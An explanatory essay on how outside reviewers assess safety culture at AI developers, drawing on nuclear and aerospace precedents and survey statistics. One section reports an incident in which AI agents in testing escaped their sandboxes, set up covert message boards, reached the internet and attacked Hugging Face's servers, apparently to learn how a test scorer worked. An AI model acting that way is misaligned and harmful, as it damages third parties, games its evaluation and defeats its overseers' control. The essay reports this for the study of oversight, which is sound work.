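# Independent reviews of safety culture at AI developers and the handling of staff safety concerns

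## What is reviewed, and why outsiders are asked to look

An independent review of safety culture is an inquiry by outsiders into how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine that weight from day to day. They affect whether an engineer who sees something odd mentions it, whether her manager acts on it, and what happens to a launch date when a test runs late. BP, Boeing and NASA have all undergone such reviews, usually after people died, but the idea is newer to AI developers.

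A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Its staff tend to encounter hazards first because a new model exists only inside the company until launch, and some models are never released. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a research model that only a small number of its employees used and that it never intended to release. Staff also see models without their protections. OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability without the filters that customers' versions carry, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The people who know most about how dangerous a model can be are therefore employees, whose pay and careers depend on the company that built it.

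An employee who notices a hazard will normally start with an internal channel, which is any route inside the company for reporting a safety concern, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger at one's workplace to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. This definition includes a call to the company hotline or a letter to a regulator, although in everyday speech the word is often used only for people who go to the press. A public resignation letter is a borderline case because it reaches the public but is not addressed to anyone in particular.

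### Four kinds of scrutiny

People who call for "an investigation" of an AI company can mean at least four different things, and much confusion comes from expecting one of them to serve the purpose of another.

Model evaluations test what a system can do. A typical example is ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI uses. The model gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks before July 2026. Results like these help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release, but they don't show whether anyone will act on them.

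An incident investigation examines what happened in a single episode. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has set out what it thinks an investigation should cover when an AI system misbehaves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list includes which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the system's reasoning developed during the incident. Investigators would then look for root causes, for instance by checking whether particular training runs rewarded the bad behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

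A complaint investigation examines one person's claim that the company, or a named colleague, wronged them. The investigator adjudicates the complaint, which means deciding what happened and who was at fault by a stated standard of proof, such as "more likely than not".

A culture review examines how an organisation usually behaves. The reviewers look for a pattern across many people and many months, and they can describe that pattern without finding that any named individual did wrong.

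An invented case illustrates the differences. A company plans to launch a model on a Thursday, but one safety test needs four more days. The product lead launches anyway. An engineer objects in writing, and three weeks later her manager moves her to another project.

Evaluators can run the missing test late. If the model passes, that is good news about the model, but the company was still lucky, because nobody knew the result on the Thursday.

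Incident investigators would try to establish who knew that the test was outstanding, who signed the launch form, and whether company rules allowed a waiver. They might find that the product lead ticked a box marked "waived" on the form at eleven at night without asking anyone. This account could be complete and correct without showing whether the same thing had happened before.

The engineer complains that the move was retaliation, or punishment for raising a concern. Whoever handles her complaint needs the manager's reasons, the dates, and some idea of what happened to colleagues who kept quiet. If the manager had arranged the move a month before the launch, her complaint fails, even though the company skipped the test. It is also possible that the test was an unnecessary formality and the manager still punished her for insisting on it.

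Culture reviewers would pull the records of, say, the last twenty launches. If managers waived a test only for the Thursday launch, that looks like an isolated lapse. If they waived tests for nine launches, always in the final week, and nobody ever refused a waiver, then waiving tests is a habit, and the reviewers would want to ask staff whether they had stopped objecting because it never worked. The reviewers can do all this without ruling on the engineer's complaint, and they would learn little about the other nineteen launches from a ruling in her favour.

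So the four questions can have almost any combination of answers. A company can have a harmless model, a blameless manager and a bad habit all at once, and publishing good news about the model and the manager does not address the habit.

### How culture became the issue

The phrase "safety culture" entered public argument about AI developers in May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who left the same month, had led the "Superalignment" team, which researched how to keep very capable future AI under human control. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Leike also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point. This is one man's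 account, though he was senior and had watched the company set those priorities. His accusation concerns a general tendency at the company, which no test of a model could confirm or refute.

OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research. Later that month it announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and make recommendations to the board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was to lead it alongside three directors. Morris noted that this was awkward because Leike had criticised the leadership's priorities and Altman would now oversee the response. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified in court that the committee twice formally requested delays to a model.

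By early 2026, the departures had spread beyond one company. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quitting within about a week of each other in February.

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. In May some agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, and later that they could reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents working on ExploitGym, but according to OpenAI's technical report the on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was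 not required". On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and found another way to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on that board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded private code. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and the company connected it to the break-in on July 20.

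No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and most of the published analysis deals with why the models behaved as they did. A reviewer of safety culture would be more interested in the earlier events of late May and June 27, when people inside the company saw something wrong but the knowledge did not reach those who needed it. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

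That has several possible explanations. The on-call staff may simply have misjudged a strange alert, nobody may have told them who could stop a run or when they should, or everyone may have understood that stopping a run would be unwelcome. OpenAI's remedies fit the second explanation, since they include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can halt a run or approve restarting it. The published timeline is consistent with all three. Only the third is squarely about culture, though the second is partly about it, because a company that cared enough would probably have written the rules. An outside reviewer would have to talk to the staff involved to tell the explanations apart, and find out how often anyone had stopped a run before and how colleagues reacted.

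California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court had tested these claims as of the filing. It also reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

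The reply has some force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. An escape alone is therefore poor evidence that one company's culture is worse than its rivals'. The unheeded warnings are better evidence, but OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of its warnings, and a fair comparison would need equally detailed timelines from the other companies.

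Staff also reacted to the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who said the company was punishing them for speaking out or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this. Its head of safety systems, whose departure critics often mention, announced that he was leaving days before the attack, so he cannot have been reacting to it.

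Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees who object loudly, or quit and speak in public, have a good record of changing what AI companies do, partly because the companies fear losing the talent they need. Resignations are harder to interpret as evidence about a company's culture. Quitting is a sacrifice, which is a reason to take the stated motives seriously, but the people who quit are a selected sample. Those who found the company's conduct acceptable stayed and mostly published nothing, as did those who were worried but afraid to say so. A reviewer who can interview both of these groups in confidence learns things that resignation letters can't show.

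### Why someone from outside

A company can investigate itself, and sometimes does so honestly. The most damaging fact about the Hugging Face incident, the June 27 advice to let the run continue, is public because OpenAI published it. Company investigators also start with advantages that outsiders lack, because they know the systems, have the logs, and know whom to ask.

The difficulty is greater when a company reviews its own habits. Managers would be judging the effects of priorities they set themselves. Employees may not tell a colleague from the legal department what they would tell an outsider who promised to keep their names confidential. People who share a habit, such as always waiving a particular requirement, often can't see it, so nobody thinks to write it down. A company facing a lawsuit over its culture also gains little credibility by reviewing that culture itself and declaring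 it sound.

The two reports of August 2026 mostly did not cover this subject. OpenAI confined its report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing separately how it responds to such incidents. METR's review covered the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks as concerning models, training and monitoring. A reviewer of safety culture would instead need the launch records, the on-call logs and a private interview with the person who took the alert on June 27.

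## What safety culture means

The phrase "safety culture" comes from a report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards. The report did not define the phrase, but the group did so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4 after the group's initials. *Safety Culture* defines it as the mix of characteristics and attitudes, among staff and in the organisation as a whole, that makes safety "an overriding priority" and ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance".

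"Overriding" means that safety takes priority when it conflicts with production or a schedule. "Warranted by their significance" means that more serious issues should get more attention. If a plant's staff treated a cracked floor tile like a cracked coolant pipe, they would soon have no attention left for the pipe. Staff can apply this standard only if someone can tell how significant an issue is. An engineer usually can with a cracked pipe, but it is much less clear that anyone can with an unexpected message between two AI agents.

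The group added that attitudes are intangible but have tangible effects, which outsiders can use to judge them. It also said that good practices are not enough if people carry them out "mechanically". It predicted that every organisation would respond to its description with "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long set of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

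The definition is still in use, though it has loosened somewhat. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) gives the IAEA's 2016 wording, which no longer mentions nuclear plants. Other industries use other definitions, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, written for Britain's railways, says that no universal one exists. The most quoted alternative is the Confederation of British Industry's "The way we do things around here", which is memorable but gives a reviewer little to check.

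### Schein, Reason and the American regulator

Edgar Schein, an American management scholar, divided organisational culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as forms, meetings and launch procedures. Espoused values are what the organisation says it believes. The deepest level is basic assumptions, which people take so much for granted that they rarely state them. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice for uncovering these assumptions, which is to find a place where conduct conflicts with stated values and then work out what is driving the conduct.

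Suppose a developer's policy lets any engineer stop a training run, but the logs show forty alerts in a year and no stopped runs. The alerts may all have been trivial, or everyone may assume that stopping a run wastes expensive computing time and that raising a false alarm makes a person look nervous. A questionnaire might miss this assumption because people don't easily report one they have never noticed. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says in the World Nuclear News article *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously".

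James Reason, a British psychologist whose interest in organisational accidents began with Chernobyl, according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, was more concerned with how information moves. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) he described an "informed culture", in which the people who run a system know the current state of its hazards. It has four parts:

- In a reporting culture, people own up to errors and near misses.
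- In a just culture, they can do so without punishment for honest mistakes, although recklessness still has consequences.
- In a flexible culture, authority passes in an emergency to whoever understands the problem, whatever their rank.
- In a learning culture, managers draw conclusions from the reports and change something.

The parts of a safety culture depend on each other. Staff stop reporting if they expect punishment or see that reports change nothing. *Safety culture*, a briefing from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes people ignoring a known hazard because they see that reports change nothing, or because ignoring it has become "custom and practice".

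In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a policy statement that lists nine traits of a positive safety culture: leaders' safety values and actions, problem identification and resolution, personal accountability, work processes, continuous learning, an environment for raising concerns, effective safety communication, a respectful work environment, and a questioning attitude. The statement sets out the commission's expectations and is not a regulation. It lists a questioning attitude separately from an environment for raising concerns, and a company can easily have one without the other. AI developers hire people with a questioning attitude, but those people may not feel free to put doubts about a launch in writing.

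### Climate, compliance and safety departments

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in a survey. It can drop within a week of a round of dismissals and recover a few months later, while their underlying habits stay the same. A survey therefore shows a reviewer the current mood, and how much it shows beyond that depends on its validity.

Safety culture is more than compliance with rules. It matters most when no rule applies, or when following the rules properly would delay a launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens inside those processes.

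Written policies are a weak guide for the same reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the safety policies of 12 AI developers and gave 8 of them 10% or lower on risk culture. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got 50%, with credit for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments. Two months later, an anonymous former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The former employee may have exaggerated, but the complaint was about what people did, while a score for documents measures what Schein calls espoused values. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond whether policies exist and check whether a developer looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. It uses a scale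 from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, marked by blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones to "generative" cultures at the top.

A company can also have a safety department and a poor safety culture. Elon Musk argues that a company doesn't need the department. In February 2026, after xAI's safety team had left, he answered critics on X. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, paraphrases him as saying that safety teams are powerless and fake and exist to reassure outsiders, and quotes his claim that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of safe companies without safety teams.

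This argument has some merit. A separate safety department can let everyone else treat safety as somebody else's problem, and a department that nobody has to listen to gives false comfort. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, makes a similar point about official critics. If they lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions, they may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. But that seems to be an argument for giving the department power, and Musk used it to do without one. The IAEA's advisory group wrote that the highest level of safety requires everyone's dedication, and also that large organisations need independent internal units that scrutinise safety practices and report to senior management. An engineer with a deadline has a reason to think the last test is a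 formality, so someone without that reason should also be checking.

Tesla and SpaceX are also poor comparisons, because federal regulators can order car recalls and must license rocket launches, but no American regulator licenses the release of a chatbot. The evidence from inside xAI is thin but unfavourable. Besides the former employees' complaints, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit that has not yet gone to trial. By July, Musk himself wanted rival developers to review each other's most advanced models before release, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Such reviews would be less necessary if everyone at a company already did the job of safety.

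### How deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how a safety culture decays without anyone deciding that it should, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the case of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. With that defensible engineering judgement, the programme began to tolerate a departure from the design.

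Later flights returned safely with more eroded rings. The engineers recorded each safe return as support for the earlier judgement, so they came to expect erosion, and worse erosion looked like a modest extension of what they had already accepted. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot where gas had blown past a ring, but the flights continued.

On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's boosters, argued in a teleconference against launching *Challenger* the next morning. By then, as Barkett and colleagues put it, the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers had once been required to show that a flight was safe, but now the people urging delay had to show that it was unsafe. They had a worrying pattern but no proof, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds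 after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

In Vaughan's account, the managers believed the launch was safe and had reached that belief through the proper procedures. She argued against the view that they were "amoral calculators" who knew the danger, weighed it against the cost of delay and gambled. If she is right, finding and punishing rule-breakers will do little to prevent accidents, because hardly anyone broke a rule. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

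Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan and her successors. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. "Structural secrecy" keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even without a cover-up, because different parts of a divided organisation receive different information. Independent overseers grow close to the people they oversee. Barkett and colleagues think all four are present at AI developers. Each release that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard next time, and the developers write, run and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

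Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this is an analogy. Departures of safety researchers and repeated rewrites of safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but equally consistent with companies learning in difficult conditions. As a partial test, the paper proposes comparing each revision of a developer's safety policy with what happened just before it. Loosening the rules after a rival's launch would suggest normalisation, while changing them after new safety findings would suggest learning. The paper leaves this test to future work, and it would suit a culture reviewer well because much of the material is public.

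OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack only partly fit the theory. The early signs never reached the leaders who handled the July response, which is close to a textbook case of structural secrecy. Normalisation is harder to show. The engineers Vaughan studied had more than four years and over twenty flights to get used to erosion, whereas OpenAI's published timeline covers a few weeks. The June 27 advice to let the run continue would count as normalisation if the on-call staff had already let a long series of similar alerts pass, which a reviewer could check.

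### Does culture explain anything?

One objection is that the concept explains accidents only in hindsight. Investigators who find shortcuts and ignored warnings after an accident conclude that the culture was bad, but they might have found much the same shortcuts at a company that had no accident. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for normalisation exists only after the failure it predicts, and that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. The objection is strong against investigations that begin after an accident. It is weaker against a reviewer who fixes the indicators in advance and applies them to organisations that have not had one, because the reviewer's findings can turn out to be wrong.

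Another, political objection is that if the trouble lies in attitudes, the remedy is training and posters, and executives need not change the budgets, bonuses and deadlines they set. Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. Chernobyl is an awkward precedent because the IAEA's advisory group first put most of the blame on the reactor's operators, but in 1992 gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to Soviet institutions that had not told the operators about its defects. Kroll and colleagues add that a planned safety test was delayed into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their quotas, leaving the late shift with a hazard it did not recognise.

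I think this objection damages the way people use the concept more than the concept itself.

The 1991 definition covers both the framework that management provides and the attitudes of staff, so a review of attitudes alone covers only half of it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. Culture can make the junior pilot willing to consider this, but the override will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

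Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, made the most radical objection. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will fail whatever their culture. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should redesign such systems or, where the possible harm is too great, give them up.

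Researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" treat small irregularities as warnings and have people cross-check each other's work. They spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt operations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed such habits into principles, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends three of them to AI researchers: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, and commitment to resilience.

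Neither side can easily refute the other. Perrow predicted that accidents would be rare but inevitable, so a good record over twenty years doesn't contradict him, and the Berkeley group chose its organisations because they had good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on near misses with American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better. But their claims are partly compatible, because good habits can make accidents rarer even if they can't make them impossible. The two sides still disagree about how bad the worst accident could be.

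AI development is complex in Perrow's sense, but how tightly coupled it is depends partly on the developer. A reactor needs cooling even after shutdown, while a company can stop a training run and lose little except time and money. But being able to stop is of little use if nobody is watching for problems or nobody dares to stop the work. OpenAI, for example, noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over.

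### Robinson's essay and the case for iterative deployment

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports it publishes with its major launches. On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

1. OpenAI grew by trial and error. It releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment.
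2. This method guarantees periodic failures, and they grow as the systems become more capable, as CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* quotes him.
3. Serious failures are already happening. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* lists his examples as the agent swarm and a model that got round its internet restrictions.
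4. An irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any reactor meltdown, yet developers work with far less redundancy than nuclear operators, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports.
5. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a more capable model will behave safely when people aren't looking.
6. The root of the trouble is a culture of "extreme confidence" and "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, in the words that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes.

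He concludes that the time for trial and error is over. He says developers should bring in safety experts from other fields and wait for new science before building significantly more capable systems.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which the company's own record supports. The link to iterative deployment is looser than the essay suggests, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in internal testing. Holding back a product would not have prevented it. The attack supports a broader complaint about learning from failure in the laboratory as well as in the market. Robinson's most useful evidence about culture is his statement that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. This is also his easiest evidence to check, because a reviewer could use personnel records.

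Robinson wanted the debate to go deeper than particular rules or new laws, but he did not suggest that culture could replace law. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he told WBOI that government could make fail-safes an expectation, so that one tired person's error doesn't end in disaster.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also listed improvements such as tighter security in its research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The pauses are some evidence that the company cares about more than speed. But the listed improvements are controls, and Robinson's criticism was about the habits that determine whether controls work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI,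 a former colleague of Robinson's, conceded more than the company did, calling the core of the critique "substantial and correct" in a post reproduced on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

The case for iterative deployment is that real use exposes problems that no laboratory test finds, and that it is better to meet them while the systems are weak. Robinson agrees that this worked for chatbots. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it "a massive success", and added that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who once helped to spread the idea and now regrets it, drew a distinction that both sides could use. In his view, companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but releasing products with flaws they already know about speeds up releases without speeding up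 learning. Launch records would show whether a company had known about a product's flaws before releasing it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about OpenAI but objects that Robinson is asking for the culture the industry needed six months earlier. He thinks even nuclear-grade care would not be enough for systems more intelligent than people.

### What carries over from reactors and aircraft

Other industries have borrowed ideas from the nuclear industry before. *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture lessons learned* (2018) argues that thirty years of experience had proved high-level principles that railways could use. However, railway operators already knew what derailments were and what usually caused them, whereas AI developers may know less about the accidents they need to prevent.

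Kroll and colleagues think AI's novelty is overstated. In their view, rushed work and unwelcome bad news look much the same in a bank, a shipyard and a software company, and they see no need to reinvent safety. Barkett and colleagues are more cautious about applying lessons from other industries to AI. An engineer can remove an O-ring and measure the damage, but the relevant properties of an AI model are harder to measure, and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. They also note that AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that this awareness is enough.

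Both papers can be right, because the practices differ in how much knowledge of the hazard they require. Staff can report anomalies without fear of blame, managers can answer objections in writing, and a company can give someone outside the launch team authority to halt a run, even without a settled theory of how models fail. Other practices depend heavily on such a theory. An operating limit is only as reliable as the measurements used to set it, and calculating the probability of failure requires failure rates, which nobody has for a new kind of model.

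Redundancy, which Robinson explicitly asks for, falls somewhere in between. A second mechanic helps because he is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first on the same night. If a developer uses one AI model to watch another with similar training, both may well miss the same thing. Adding a human reviewer helps only if that person can follow what the agents are doing.

The 1991 definition does not settle what to do when nobody can judge how significant a hazard is. Barkett and colleagues would return to the burden of proof NASA once used, so that a model advances to the next stage only on positive evidence that it is safe. They would also ensure that the people who can stop a model do not answer to the people who want to release it. If Robinson is right that the science for producing evidence of safety doesn't exist yet, a developer that adopted this burden of proof might have to stop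 at its current models for years.

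## How a review gathers and weighs evidence about culture

Two nuclear agencies have published detailed procedures for reviewing a safety culture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote one, last revised in April 2025, for its inspectors to use at plants where failures have already prompted a special inspection. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) covers similar methods for organisations that review themselves. Both agencies had power plants in mind, so a reviewer at an AI developer would have to adapt much of the guidance.

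A weakness of the American procedure is that inspectors arrive after a failure, when they already know the outcome. A team that reviewed the NRC's safety culture programme recommended letting inspectors evaluate culture earlier, at plants with milder problems, when circumstances warrant it.

### Terms of reference and documents

A review starts with its terms of reference, the document that sets its questions, powers, access and rules on publication. A narrow scope can determine the outcome before interviews begin. If a developer asks for a review of "consumer product launches", the reviewers won't see the on-call log for an internal training run. That scope would also leave out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of internal testing.

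NRC inspectors choose questions relevant to the failures that prompted the inspection. They must also include at least one question for each of ten traits, the nine in the agency's policy statement plus decision-making, so that the questions cover more than those failures. When a plant operator commissions its own independent assessment at the agency's request, NRC inspectors check that its scope and method match the request. A review's terms should also name the standard the reviewers will judge by, because reviewers who pick the standard after reading the interviews can make almost any company look good or bad.

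Next, the NRC requests documents. Besides policies and accident reports, it asks for a year of minutes from senior management meetings, records of how managers set budgets, redacted performance reviews from every department, and the documents that determine managers' bonuses. It also asks for minutes of meetings about the chilling effect of disciplinary action, in which staff stay silent because they fear the same treatment as a disciplined colleague. From these documents, inspectors might calculate what share of annual reviews mention an employee's safety decisions, or how often managers' emails stress deadlines compared with safety.

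Documents are good evidence of what an organisation intends and pays for, but weaker evidence of what its people do. The IAEA warns that a company may have written a document mainly to satisfy outsiders, or copied it from another company without changing how anyone works. A bonus formula is harder to fake than a policy because the company has used it to pay people.

### The staff survey

A survey can reach everyone in a week and lets people answer anonymously. Reviewers can also use it to compare teams, or the same team in different years. The NRC's own assessments don't include a survey, but its inspectors examine surveys that plant operators have run, starting with the wording. Each question should cover one topic. "I can raise concerns and managers act on them" is a bad question because someone who speaks freely but gets ignored can't answer it accurately. Inspectors also ask whether supervisors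 stayed in the room while staff answered, and whether the company had recently laid people off.

Suppose a developer surveys its 1,000 staff and 600 answer, of whom 480 agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The reported figure is 80%, but the true share of all staff could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the other 400 would have agreed, to 88%, if all of them would have. The width of that range, 40 percentage points, equals the share of staff who did not answer. The IAEA cautions that a response rate under 70% can undermine a survey's validity, but even at 70% the range is 30 points wide.

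Both limits are unlikely. The true share would fall below half only if fewer than 20 of the 400 staff who didn't respond agreed. It is more plausible that half of them would agree, which gives 68%. Some people don't answer because they are on holiday or tired of surveys. Others may not trust the promise of anonymity, and they are the people the question is about, so the headline figure may well be too high. It could also be too low if people with a grievance are keener to answer.

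Reviewers can replace some of this guesswork with evidence. An outside survey firm can record who replied, separately from their answers, and contact 40 randomly chosen staff who did not reply. If all 40 respond and 20 agree, the estimate for the company is 68%, give or take about six points. Those 40 may be more guarded, though, because they are answering someone who knows their names.

A company-wide average can mislead even when everyone answers the survey. Suppose 80% of 600 respondents agree that they could raise a safety concern without fear. Forty of the 600 work on the safety team, and only 18 of them (45%) agree, compared with 82.5% of the other 560. The team is so small that leaving it out would raise the company's result by only 2.5 points. A board that saw only the 80% would not know that the staff most likely to have a safety concern were the most afraid to raise it.

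Breaking the results down by team helps only if the questions detect real differences between teams. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* describes a safety culture scale that failed to distinguish between groups in the same plant, even though they should have differed.

### Whether survey scores track safety

The best test of this in the nuclear industry is Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's safety institute. In the summer of 2010, the institute invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each American nuclear site to take a survey. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable sets of answers from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree)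 to 7 (strongly agree).

The researchers averaged the survey answers at each plant and correlated the averages with records of the plants' performance in 2010 and then in 2011. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that plants with better survey scores had fewer problems.

| Plant record | Correlation with 2010 record | Correlation with 2011 record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
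| Concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Workplace injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Morrow and colleagues tested the overall score against 11 records in each of the two years. Thirteen of those 22 correlations were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result. So the scores contain some information about safety, but not much. The overall score and emergency shutdowns in 2010 shared about 14% of their variation, a figure found by squaring the correlation between them.

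Results are similar in other industries. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and injury rates across 11 studies. Christian and colleagues (2009) found −0.39 for accidents and injuries across six studies. Clarke (2006) found a link of 0.22 in studies of accidents before the survey and 0.35 in studies of accidents after it. Climate correlates more strongly, at 0.43 to 0.61, with how safely employees say they behave, but there the same employees report both the climate and their own behavior.

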